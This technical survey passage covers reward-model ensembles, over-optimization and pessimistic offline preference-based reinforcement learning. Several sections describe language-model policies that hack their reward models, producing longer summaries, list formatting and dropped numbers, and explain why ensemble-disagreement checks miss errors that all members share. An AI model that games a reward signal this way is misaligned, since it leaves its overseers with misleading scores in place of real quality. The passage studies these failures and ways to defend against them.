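Most work on reward ensembles comes from language models, where a policy that keeps improving its score on a reward model eventually gets worse by the true standard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, called over-optimization, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained five smaller reward models on its labels, all starting from the same pretrained language model and differing only in the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

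One study scored responses with five reward models and compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. Using the average led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not, even at 12,500 responses per prompt.

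Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic scores reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the five reward models during training with noisy labels. It rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the average score, but only about 20% when the objective penalized variance. Optimization therefore did move the policy towards outputs on which the reward models disagreed, and the variance penalty limited this movement.

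Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but their scores diverged on the outputs of optimized policies, and diverged more between models from different pretraining runs. In a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with one reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

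Even the more diverse ensembles missed some errors because every member rewarded them. After training for helpfulness, roughly 50% of answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy.

A penalty can miss such an error even when disagreement grows. Suppose labellers slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per unit of extra length. At ten extra units, far beyond the data, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 0.7. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves a bonus of 9.3. The penalty weight would have to exceed 14 to stop extra length from raising the penalised reward.

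The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they graded with a separate language model that was not trained on that data.

### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Write each reward model's error as c + u, where c is common to all J models and u is specific to one. If these parts are independent, then

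variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across models. The common error c appears only in the first line. Take five models with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1. Their disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of the average's error is 0.2. Now take five with Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1. Disagreement falls to 0.08, while the error variance rises to 0.92. The second ensemble looks ten times as safe and is much worse.

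No formula can recover c from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the models were accurate and long answers really were worth 2 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding shared errors takes outside evidence or further assumptions. Adding models doesn't remove shared errors either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that as an ensemble of independently drawn reward models grows, the true reward from optimizing its average score approaches the true reward from optimizing the average of all such models, so any bias in that average remains.

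How much error do real models share? The best recent measurements concern language models used as judges, which compare two responses directly, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompts). For J judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

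J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is about 3.5 here. However many judges one added at that correlation, the figure would stay below 4.8. Two judges fine-tuned from the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the equivalent number by only 0.11. That is close to how most reward ensembles are built.

The more accurate models' errors were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' results, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company, which partly revises the second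 finding. Adding weaker open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

Visible disagreement between ensemble members is therefore weak evidence that they don't share errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one shared language model and still found substantial variance between their scores. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on a shared model limited over-optimization about as well as three full reward models, while using less memory. But the heads can only disagree about how to use the shared model's features. If none of those features separates a good answer from a convincing bad one, all the heads will miss the difference.

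*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) detects some shared errors without labels by counting the contradictions that several models have in common. Two contradictory judgements can't both be right, so each shared contradiction reveals a shared error, and the count gives a lower bound on shared error. The method misses errors that are consistent with one another. This is a serious gap for reward models, because a model that gives every response a single number always produces a consistent ranking.

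### Single models that detect unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the data, regardless of whether the models agree about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with one reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short vector. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts the preference labels and discard the rest. The method measures how far a response's vector lies from those of the original model's responses, giving more weight to directions in which those responses vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers. A penalty on this distance could in principle catch the long summaries that every member of an ensemble scores highly.

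In tests with Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers to those from a lowest-score ensemble on 45.5% of helpfulness prompts and the ensemble's on 16.7%, with ties on the rest. Most of that advantage came from the reward model, InfoRM, which did nearly as well without the distance penalty (44.0% to 17.7%). The penalty mattered more on prompts about harmful requests, where the full method beat InfoRM alone by 39.2% to 16.3%. GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the final verdicts, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both. Distance is also an imperfect sign of error, because a response can be unusual because it is better.

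*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) instead bases uncertainty on how often people have compared a trajectory. Its reward model predicts a distribution, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. In the simplest version, which treats all win rates as equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of winning has a standard deviation of 0.18 for a trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons and 0.04 for one that won 75 of 100. The policy then maximizes an average over its worst outcomes, so it avoids trajectories whose high win rate comes from only a few comparisons. This handles scarce labels well, but not biased ones. If labellers reliably prefer a robot that only appears to have grasped the object, a hundred comparisons will lead the model to assign the failed grasp a high reward with little uncertainty.

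### When both models are wrong

An agent with two learned models usually gets two separate uncertainty penalties, one from disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models and one from disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. Both penalties can be near zero for a plan that fails. For example, a robot arm may narrowly miss a cup when every dynamics model predicted that the cup would rise with the gripper. The reward models also agree, because the predicted state looks like a success, and they score that state correctly. This case is realistic, since *DreamTrue* found that the typical mistake of its video models was to turn failed grasps into completed ones.

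Suppose instead that only one of five dynamics models makes this mistake. The reward models still agree on every predicted state. The dynamics models differ only in the cup's position, perhaps by a few centimetres, which may be within their usual spread. But if success is worth 1 and failure 0, the five predicted returns are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Measuring spread in the return therefore captures the large difference in value that a small difference in state can make.

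This suggests an ensemble of complete pairs, each with its own dynamics model and reward model, in which the agent compares the returns that the pairs predict for a whole plan. This needs no separate weights for the two uncertainties, and it includes the interaction between them. For the risky plan in the running example, suppose two dynamics models put the probability of reaching the goal at 0.6 and 1.0, and two reward models score the goal at 0.6 and 1.0. Each ensemble on its own has a standard deviation of 0.2, whichever way the models are paired:

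| Pairing | Predicted returns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High with high, low with low | 1.00, 0.36 | 0.32 |
| High with low | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 |
| All four combinations | 1.00, 0.60, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.23 |

Fixed pairs make sense when both models in a pair learn from the same resampled records, because their errors may then be linked. When the preference labels come from a separate dataset, any pairing is arbitrary. Running all combinations is safer because it includes every pair in which both models' errors inflate the estimated return. This takes little extra computation. For a given plan, the imagined trajectories depend only on the dynamics model, so five models of each kind need only five sets of trajectories, and each reward model can score every set to give 25 returns. In a random environment, each set must still be large enough to average out chance.

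Pairing each dynamics model with each reward model does not help in the first version of the grasping example. If all five dynamics models predict that the cup is lifted and all five reward models score the result as a success, all 25 returns are 1 and their spread is zero.

Many offline agents already have ensembles that pair a reward model with a world model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, each ensemble member predicted both the next state and the reward. But they calculated the penalties one step at a time and checked them against errors in the next state, not in the return. Their replay method could fairly easily settle whether the spread in return ranks overestimates better than the two separate warnings do, by replaying policies whose returns the models overestimate in the simulator. None of the experiments above makes that comparison, so the case for pairs rests on the arithmetic.

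## Planning against the worst pair of reward and dynamics

An ensemble of complete pairs of reward and dynamics models gives several estimates of a plan's return, and a cautious agent could act on the lowest. Worst-case planning extends this from a few trained pairs to every pair that fits the data. The agent values each policy under the pair that gives it the lowest return, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose the risky plan's two estimates could each be wrong by up to 0.3. Its worst case is then p = 0.5 and r = 0.5, for a value of 0.25. If the safe plan's estimates could each be wrong by only 0.05, its worst case is 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.38, so the agent correctly chooses the safe plan.

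### Two confidence sets and one objective

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an agent that learns both models from N pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory is H steps long, and a label marks the better one in each pair. The agent learns the dynamics model from the recorded steps and the reward model from the labels. The reward model scores each whole trajectory between 0 and r_max, and this score need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps.

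The agent finds the best-fitting reward model and the best-fitting dynamics model, then keeps every model of each kind whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, is within a margin ζ of the best. For the treatment that led to recovery in 30 of 40 recorded cases, a margin of 2 keeps every recovery probability from 0.60 to 0.87. With 300 recoveries in 400 cases, the same margin gives a narrower range of about 0.71 to 0.79.

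The agent then solves

max over π, min over r and P, of [V(π; r, P) − V_ref(r)],

where r and P range over their confidence sets. V(π; r, P) is the average score that r gives to the trajectories π would produce under P, and V_ref(r) is the average score that r gives to a reference set of trajectories, usually recorded ones. Subtracting V_ref cancels the constant that preference labels leave undetermined. It also gives the agent a fallback. If the dynamics are known, the policy that produced the reference trajectories scores exactly zero under every r. The agent's choice must do at least as well in the worst case, so it is no worse than that policy in reality, provided that the reward set contains the truth.

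### Why the chosen policy cannot lose much

The true model usually fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so if ζ is large enough, the two sets contain the true reward and the true dynamics with high probability. When they do, a policy's minimum value relative to the reference over both sets is no higher than its true relative value. By the three-part argument for pessimism, the agent's loss against any comparison policy g is then at most the amount by which the agent underestimates g's relative value.

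Let r₋ and P₋ be the worst pair for g, and let r\* and P\* be the truth. Changing one model at a time splits the underestimate into

reward term: [V(g; r\*, P\*) − V_ref(r\*)] − [V(g; r₋, P\*) − V_ref(r₋)]

dynamics term: V(g; r₋, P\*) − V(g; r₋, P₋).

When no reference is subtracted, the safe plan's reward term is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and its dynamics term is 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. These add up to 0.0675, so the plan the agent chooses is at most 0.0675 worse than the safe plan.

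An uncertainty penalty has to bound the reward error on states the dynamics model generates. Here, the reward term covers only trajectories that g would really produce. The dynamics term applies r₋ to generated trajectories, but bounding it requires only that no score exceed r_max.

Zhan and colleagues' bound has one part for each term. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

V(g) − V(c) ≤ κ C_R √(1/N) + H r_max C_P √(1/N),

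where c is the chosen policy, and C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover g. The logarithms grow with the size of the two model families. The factor κ measures how hard it is to infer scores from choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is about 5 when scores range from 0 to 1, 150 when they range up to 5, and 22,000 when they range up to 10. The reason is that labellers pick a much better trajectory almost every time. They choose it 99.3% of the time if the gap is 5 and 99.8% if it is 6, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two gaps apart. Zhan and colleagues show that labels comparing single actions can avoid this growth, under extra assumptions about how clearly the best action stands out.

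### Covering steps and covering whole trajectories

C_P is the largest ratio, over all candidate dynamics models and time steps, of a model's average error in next-state probabilities on the steps g would take to its root-mean-square error on recorded steps. C_R is the corresponding ratio for reward models, whose errors are measured on pairs of trajectories. A reward model's error on a pair is the difference between the score gap it predicts and the true gap. For C_R, the average error is taken over pairs made of one trajectory from g and one reference trajectory, and the root-mean-square error is taken over the labelled pairs.

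C_R can be very large even when C_P is small, because each label covers a whole trajectory. Suppose the data were collected by choosing between two actions at random for 20 steps, and g always takes the first action. At each step, the first action is only twice as likely under g as in the data. But g takes it 20 times in a row every time, while only about one in a million recorded trajectories does. C_R can be as large as the square root of this million-to-one ratio, about 1,000, and the number of labels needed grows with C_R squared.

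C_R reaches this size only if the reward family is very flexible. Suppose every candidate scores a trajectory by a constant times the number of times the first action appears in it. The average gap in this count between g and the data is 10, and the typical gap between two recorded trajectories is √10, so C_R is only about 3.2. The perfect trajectory doesn't need to be labeled, because the constant that fits the other trajectories also determines its score.

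Without such structure, covering each step is not enough. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example that reduces to two steps and two actions, A and B. Every recorded trajectory takes A once and B once, in either order, so the data cover both actions well at both steps. Either A is worth 1 each time and B nothing, or the reverse. Every recorded trajectory totals 1 in both cases, so the labels are coin tosses, and the agent cannot learn from them which action is better. The best policy repeats the better action and earns 2. In at least one of the two cases, the agent's expected total is at least 1 lower. If the records included numerical rewards for each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the better action.

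### Replacing the sets with a price

The max-min problem is very hard to solve as stated. For each policy, the agent has to find the worst models in two sets that, for neural networks, have no simple description. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem nearly intractable and make the same objection to Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues' method, whose penalties are the widths of such sets. For known dynamics, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the limit on r with a penalty for poor fit to the labels. The agent can then alternate gradient steps that improve the policy with steps that make the reward model less favourable to that policy.

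Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO, turns this into a game between the policy and the reward model. The reward model minimizes the policy's value relative to the data, plus a penalty for every change in the score gaps between recorded trajectories. Kang and Oh explain that penalizing lost likelihood with a fixed weight would not give a guarantee. APPO searches over value functions instead of reward models. Given the dynamics, each value function implies a reward, which is the value of an action minus the expected value of what follows.

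This makes APPO easy to run, but it adjusts only the reward to make the policy look worse. The fitted dynamics model stays fixed, and the version that Kang and Oh tested uses the recorded next states instead of a dynamics model. In theory, APPO also needs more data, since halving the guaranteed loss takes up to 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, compared with four times as many for Zhan and colleagues' method.

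### MCP's objective and algorithm

MCP, short for model-based conservative planning, lets both models move. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, define its objective as

max over π, min over r and P, of [V(π; r, P) − V_ref(r) + λ₁E₁(r) + λ₂E₂(P)].

E₁ is the average change in the score gap between labelled trajectories when r replaces the best-fitting reward model. E₂ is the average change in the probabilities of the recorded transitions, summed over the steps, when P replaces the best-fitting dynamics model. Both averages are over the data, so changing a model's predictions far from the data has little or no effect on E₁ or E₂. A policy that depends on those predictions therefore gets a low worst-case value.

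Ignoring constant factors, lowering a state's reward reduces the minimization's objective whenever the policy visits that state more than λ₁ times as often as the data do. With λ₁ = 10, a state that makes up 1% of the data loses its reward once the policy spends more than about 10% of its time there. So λ₁ acts as a limit on how poorly the data may cover a policy. This fits the theory, in which Wang and Zhou set λ₁ in proportion to C_R. Smaller weights make the agent more pessimistic, whereas with an uncertainty penalty, larger weights do.

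MCP starts with a policy that picks every action with equal probability, then repeats two steps:

1. Find the reward model and dynamics model that minimize the objective for the current policy.
2. Multiply each action's probability by exp(η × its predicted return under those models), and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted returns of 1 and 0, one update with a learning rate η of 0.1 raises the better action's probability from 0.50 to about 0.525. Small steps matter because the worst models change whenever the policy does. After T rounds, MCP outputs a random mixture of all the policies it produced.

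### A bound that depends on the path of training

Without constants and logarithms, the bound on MCP's loss has three terms:

r_max √(1/T) + κ r_max C_R √(1/N) + H r_max (C_P + M_P) √(1/N).

The first term comes from stopping after T rounds, and more computation shrinks it. The other two are the same reward and dynamics terms as before, except that C_R and C_P are now ratios of average errors.

M_P is a new term that weakens the result. It is an error ratio like C_P, but for the policies that MCP produces during training and the dynamics models it pairs them with. Zhan and colleagues need the data to cover only one good policy, but MCP's bound also gets worse if any policy produced along the way visits steps that the data cover poorly. These policies include the random one at the start of training, which tries all actions. The minimization can also make M_P large, because it favours dynamics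 models that are wrong where the data are thin and errors barely affect the fit.

Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the path of training matters but still list MCP as needing only partial coverage. That is generous, because M_P isn't known before training and measuring it afterwards would require the true dynamics. The recommended weight λ₂ also depends on M_P, so a designer can't calculate it from the data. The coverage requirement is easier to meet if the dynamics have a known structure. For example, if each state variable depends on only a few others, the data have to cover combinations of those few variables rather than whole states.

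### Results on eight robot tasks

Wang and Zhou tested MCP on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The records came from partly trained agents that succeeded about half the time. The table compares MCP with APPO and with MR, a baseline that uses no dynamics model. MR fits a reward model and runs a standard offline algorithm on the rewards that model predicts. The last column shows results for that algorithm with the true rewards. All figures are success rates in percent.

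| Task, with 1,000 labels | MR | APPO | MCP | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 88.3 |
| Button press with wall | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
| Box close | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 78.8 |
| Dial turn | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 | 75.4 |
| Drawer open | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 98.5 |
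| Average, 1,000 labels | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 86.1 |
| Average, 500 labels | 49.2 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 86.1 |

Wang and Zhou rank the methods on each task, and MCP has the best average rank across both label counts, at 2.25, compared with 2.81 for APPO and 2.88 for MR. But APPO has a higher average success rate than MCP with either number of labels. With 1,000 labels, MCP beats APPO on six of the eight tasks, mostly by a few points, but loses by 33 points on turning the dial and 24 on closing the box. The average ranks don't reflect the size of those losses. With three random seeds for MCP and standard deviations that often exceed 10 points, the results don't show that pessimism about both models works better than pessimism about the reward alone.

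MCP did better on two simulated walking tasks with many more state variables. On Humanoid, its average return was 1,731, compared with 1,586 for MR and 1,365 for APPO. On Ant, it was 2,214, compared with 1,941 for MR and 1,638 for APPO. MCP is also practical to run. It trained in 33.5 minutes on one graphics card, including 24.2 minutes searching for the worst models, while APPO took 36.8 minutes and MR took 22.7.

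The tested program differs from the one in the theorem. It simulates only about two steps at a time, starting from recorded states, and returns the last policy instead of the mixture. It also pulls the policy towards recorded actions, which is itself a form of caution. Some of MCP's success may therefore come from imitating those actions.

### What the ablation measures

On the lever task, Wang and Zhou removed parts of MCP one at a time. The agent made little progress with either λ₁ or λ₂ set to zero. Without the reference term, learning was unstable, and a version that relied on a learned value function improved at first and then got worse.

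In the objective, the two weighted terms appear to limit pessimism, although Wang and Zhou conclude that they prevent over-optimism. Setting λ₁ to zero removes the penalty for changing the reward model, so the minimization can choose the worst reward model in the family, however badly it fits the labels. Pessimism is then unlimited, and an agent that expects every policy to fail has nothing to learn from. Making the weights very large would remove the pessimism by holding both models at their best fits.

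A separate test of different weights gives better evidence that some pessimism about each model helps. On the drawer task, raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 lowered success from 99% to 86%, and raising λ₂ from 0.03 to 1 lowered it from 99% to 80%. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, success fell from 34% at the best setting to 20% with a larger λ₁ and 26% with a larger λ₂. Very small weights also hurt. However, the differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds. The best success rate in each test also matches the one in the main results, so those results seem to rely on weights chosen by trials in the simulator.

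### One joint set or two separate ones

With two separate sets, the worst case assumes that both models are as wrong as they can be at the same time. A single joint set could exclude that combination. For the risky plan, the separate sets form a square around the estimates (0.8, 0.8), and the lowest value lies at a corner. A circular joint set of radius 0.3,

(p − 0.8)² + (r − 0.8)² ≤ 0.3²,

cuts off the corners. Its lowest value is at p = r ≈ 0.59, which gives about 0.35. The additive penalty from earlier gave 0.10. The difference matters when the alternative is a sure reward:

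| Method | Value of the risky plan | Choice against a sure 0.20 | Choice against a sure 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | 0.10 | Sure reward | Sure reward |
| Worst corner | 0.25 | Risky plan | Sure reward |
| Circular joint set | 0.35 | Risky plan | Risky plan |
| Truth | 0.25 | Risky plan | Sure reward |

The penalty is so cautious that it rejects the plan in favor of an option worth 0.20, even though the plan is worth more. The circle is not cautious enough to reject the plan in favor of an option worth 0.30, because it leaves out the true case, in which both errors are 0.3. A circle that included this case would need a radius of 0.42, and its worst case would again be 0.25.

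A joint set helps only if large errors in both models are unlikely to coincide. Suppose the two errors are independent and normal, and each set must contain the truth 95% of the time. The square then extends 2.24 standard deviations in each direction, and the circle has a radius of 2.45 standard deviations. If 2.24 standard deviations equal 0.3, the fair value for the circle is 0.32 rather than 0.35. The circle is also slightly more pessimistic than the square about plans that depend on only one of the models, because it extends further along each axis.

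Using a sphere instead of a box gains little when there are only two errors, one for each model, but much more when each of many states has its own error. For example, if a return adds up 16 independent reward errors with the same standard deviation, a box that contains all of them 95% of the time allows the total to be wrong by about 47 times that standard deviation. A sphere with the same coverage allows about 21 times.

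A joint set can also exclude combinations that don't appear in any hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses fit the data, one with p = 0.5 and r = 1, the other with p = 1 and r = 0.5. The plan is worth 0.5 under both. Using separate sets for p and r adds the pair (0.5, 0.5), which is in neither hypothesis and makes the plan worth 0.25.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose world models each predict both observations and rewards. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold, then maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them. It learns online and can defer to a mentor, such as a human. With enough pessimism, it is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less often. The design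 is idealized and assumes unlimited computing power. Modeling rewards and dynamics together also helps less when transitions and reward labels come from separate sources, because any plausible reward is then compatible with any plausible dynamics.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

Research on robust decision processes, where an agent plans for the worst model in a given set, shows how joint sets can make planning harder to compute. A set is rectangular if the worst model can be chosen for each state separately. The agent can then work backwards from the end, taking the lowest combination of reward and future value in each state. In a coupled set, an error in one state leaves less room for errors in others, so the states can't be solved one by one. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) point out in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that rectangular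 problems take polynomial time, while the general problem can be NP-hard. Some special kinds of coupled set are still tractable.

Linking reward and dynamics within a single state keeps the set rectangular, because the agent can still find the worst combination one state at a time. The circle in the running example instead couples two states, by linking a dynamics error at the start to a reward error at the goal. Zhan and colleagues' sets also couple states, even though they keep the reward and the dynamics apart, because one limit on the total log-likelihood covers errors in many states. This shared limit keeps the sets small enough for good guarantees but makes them hard to search.

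For rectangular sets, Derman and colleagues show that the agent can plan with the estimated models and subtract a suitable penalty, called a regularizer, at every step instead of searching for the worst model. The later *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the result as an equality between the robust value and the regularized value.

When only the reward is uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy's action probabilities. If the errors in a state's rewards lie in a ball of radius 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 times the length of the vector of action probabilities. It is 0.30 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.21 for one that takes each of two actions half the time. The second penalty is smaller because the two rewards can't both be 0.3 too high if the errors lie in the ball. This helps explain why methods that favour random policies tolerate some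 reward errors. Derman and colleagues stress that such methods do not cover errors in the dynamics.

Uncertain dynamics add a penalty that also depends on the value function, since a wrong transition matters only through the value of the states it leads to. The risky plan shows why this is better than a fixed penalty. The reward penalty lowers the goal from 0.8 to 0.5, which reduces the plan's value by 0.24. The dynamics penalty is then 0.3 times the lowered value of the goal, or 0.15. Together they reduce the estimate from 0.64 to 0.25, exactly the plan's value under the worst pair of reward and dynamics. The additive penalty reduced it to 0.10 because it used a goal value of 1. Worst-case planning over rectangular sets therefore amounts to a more accurate uncertainty penalty, and Derman and colleagues' algorithm takes about as long as ordinary planning.

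### When the sets miss the truth

Zhan and colleagues, Kang and Oh, and Wang and Zhou all assume that the true reward and the true dynamics belong to the families from which the agent picks its models. If they don't, the worst case in the agent's sets can be better than reality. Suppose 90% of recorded steps are easy and succeed 95% of the time, while the rest are hard and succeed half the time. If the dynamics family gives every step the same chance of success, the best fit is 0.905. With 400 records and a margin of 2, the most pessimistic model in the set still gives a hard step a 0.87 chance of success. With 40,000 records, the set narrows around the best fit, and its most pessimistic model gives 0.90, which is even further from the true 0.5.

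The guarantee holds as long as some pair in the sets does not overrate the policy the agent chooses, even if the sets don't contain the truth. If even the pair that gives the policy its lowest value overrates it by ε, the bound on the loss grows by ε. Slack in one set can therefore make up for an error in the other. If the lowest reward in the reward set were 0.6 when the true reward was 0.5, but the dynamics set included a chance of success as low as 0.4, the worst case for the risky plan would be 0.24, still below its true value of 0.25. The agent can't rely on this, because a plan that is certain to reach the same goal has no slack in its dynamics, and the agent would overrate it by 0.1.

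If neither set contains the truth, the worst pair can still overrate the policy in both reward and dynamics, and the errors multiply as before. For example, if the lowest value in the sets is 0.6 for both p and r, the agent calculates a worst case of 0.36 for the risky plan and would choose it over a sure 0.30.

For the reward, the method assumes both a family of scores and a formula that turns scores into choices. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, warn that guarantees may fail if people do not choose as the formula says. They instead represent the comparisons as linear constraints on the reward, without a formula for how people choose. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, value is also linear in the reward, so finding the worst reward is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

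The Meta-World experiments label pairs of 25-step segments by a fixed rule based on the true reward. If the segments' total rewards differ by more than 12.5, the one with the higher total always wins, and otherwise the label is a tie. This breaks the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of winning rises smoothly with the difference in reward. MCP and APPO can still learn useful policies from such labels, but their theorems don't cover these results.

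## Conservative objectives that need no uncertainty estimate

Unlike uncertainty penalties and worst-case sets, a conservative objective doesn't require a judgement about how wrong the models might be. It lowers the value of any behaviour that is rare in the data, or keeps the policy close to one that people already trust, even where the models are accurate.

### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

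Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, CQL, that uses no dynamics model. The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Ordinary training reduces the Bellman error, which is the gap between Q(s, a) and the target

r + γQ(s′, a′).

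Here r and s′ come from a recorded step, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. Nothing in the data corrects Q for unrecorded actions, so the policy drifts towards actions whose estimated values are too high.

CQL adds one term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average squared Bellman error.

The added term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows what each update does:

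Q(s, a) = target − α[π(a | s)/b(a | s) − 1],

where b is the behaviour policy, the one that produced the data. Suppose the policy takes an action half the time, but the action makes up only 10% of the records in that state. Its value falls by 4α. If the policy's only other action makes up the remaining 90%, that action's value rises by about 0.44α. On average, the policy's value in that state falls by about 1.8α. This average can never rise, because it equals α times the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero only when they match.

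Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The values of individual actions can still be overestimated, as with the one that gained 0.44α. The α needed for the guarantee falls as the data grow, but it rises as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the penalty then vanishes while the sampling error remains. In practice, too much caution seems to be the more common problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that conservative Q-functions of this type tend to underestimate values excessively.

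### COMBO's version for imagined data

CQL updates values only at recorded states, so it learns little about plans that pass through new ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extended it with a network that predicts both the next state and the reward. The agent imagines short trajectories from recorded states and trains Q on a mixture, with a fraction f of recorded steps and 1 − f of imagined ones. The added term becomes

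β × [average Q on imagined steps − average Q on recorded steps].

For a given state and action, let ρ be their share of the steps the policy takes in the learned model, and d their share of the data. If the imagined training steps follow the same policy, each update subtracts

β(ρ − d) / [fd + (1 − f)ρ].

With f = 0.5, a state-action pair that makes up 10% of imagined steps and 1% of the data loses about 1.6β. A pair that never appears in the data loses 2β, the maximum, so an action slightly outside the data gets the same penalty as one far outside it.

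The argument for a lower bound compares this penalty with the errors in the targets. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, and a pair appears n times in the data. Yu and colleagues assume that its average recorded reward is within C_r/√n of the truth, and that the absolute errors in its next-state frequencies add up to at most C_P/√n. The recorded part of the target is then wrong by at most

[C_r + 2γR C_P/(1 − γ)] / √n.

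The imagined part has no sampling error of this kind, but it inherits the errors of the learned models:

|r̂ − r| + [2γR/(1 − γ)] × (total variation distance between learned and true dynamics).

Both formulas have a reward term and a dynamics term, and the effective horizon multiplies only the dynamics term. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the multiplier is 198.

The proof shows that the average penalty over the steps the policy takes in the learned model is never negative, and that it is zero only if f is zero or the imagined steps match the data exactly. A large enough β therefore makes the average penalty exceed the average error in the targets, and the policy's estimated value falls below its true value. The guarantee covers the average over starting states, so COMBO may still overestimate the value of particular states. This is one reason it can be less pessimistic than CQL.

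COMBO can run without an estimate of the reward or dynamics model's error, but its guarantee holds only if β is large enough to cover the error they cause in the imagined targets. Nobody can verify that without an estimate of the models' errors. Suppose there are only two state-action pairs. The policy splits its imagined steps equally between them, but one makes up 10% of the data and the other 90%. With f = 0.5, the average penalty is 0.38β. If the reward model is off by 0.01 and the dynamics model by a total variation distance of 0.001, the imagined targets can be wrong by about 0.21. To cover an average error of that size, β must be at least 0.55.

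Yu and colleagues choose β from a short list by picking the setting that gives the lowest value estimates on imagined data relative to recorded data. This rule needs no trials in the environment, but it measures only how far training lowered the imagined values and cannot show whether that was enough to cover the models' errors.

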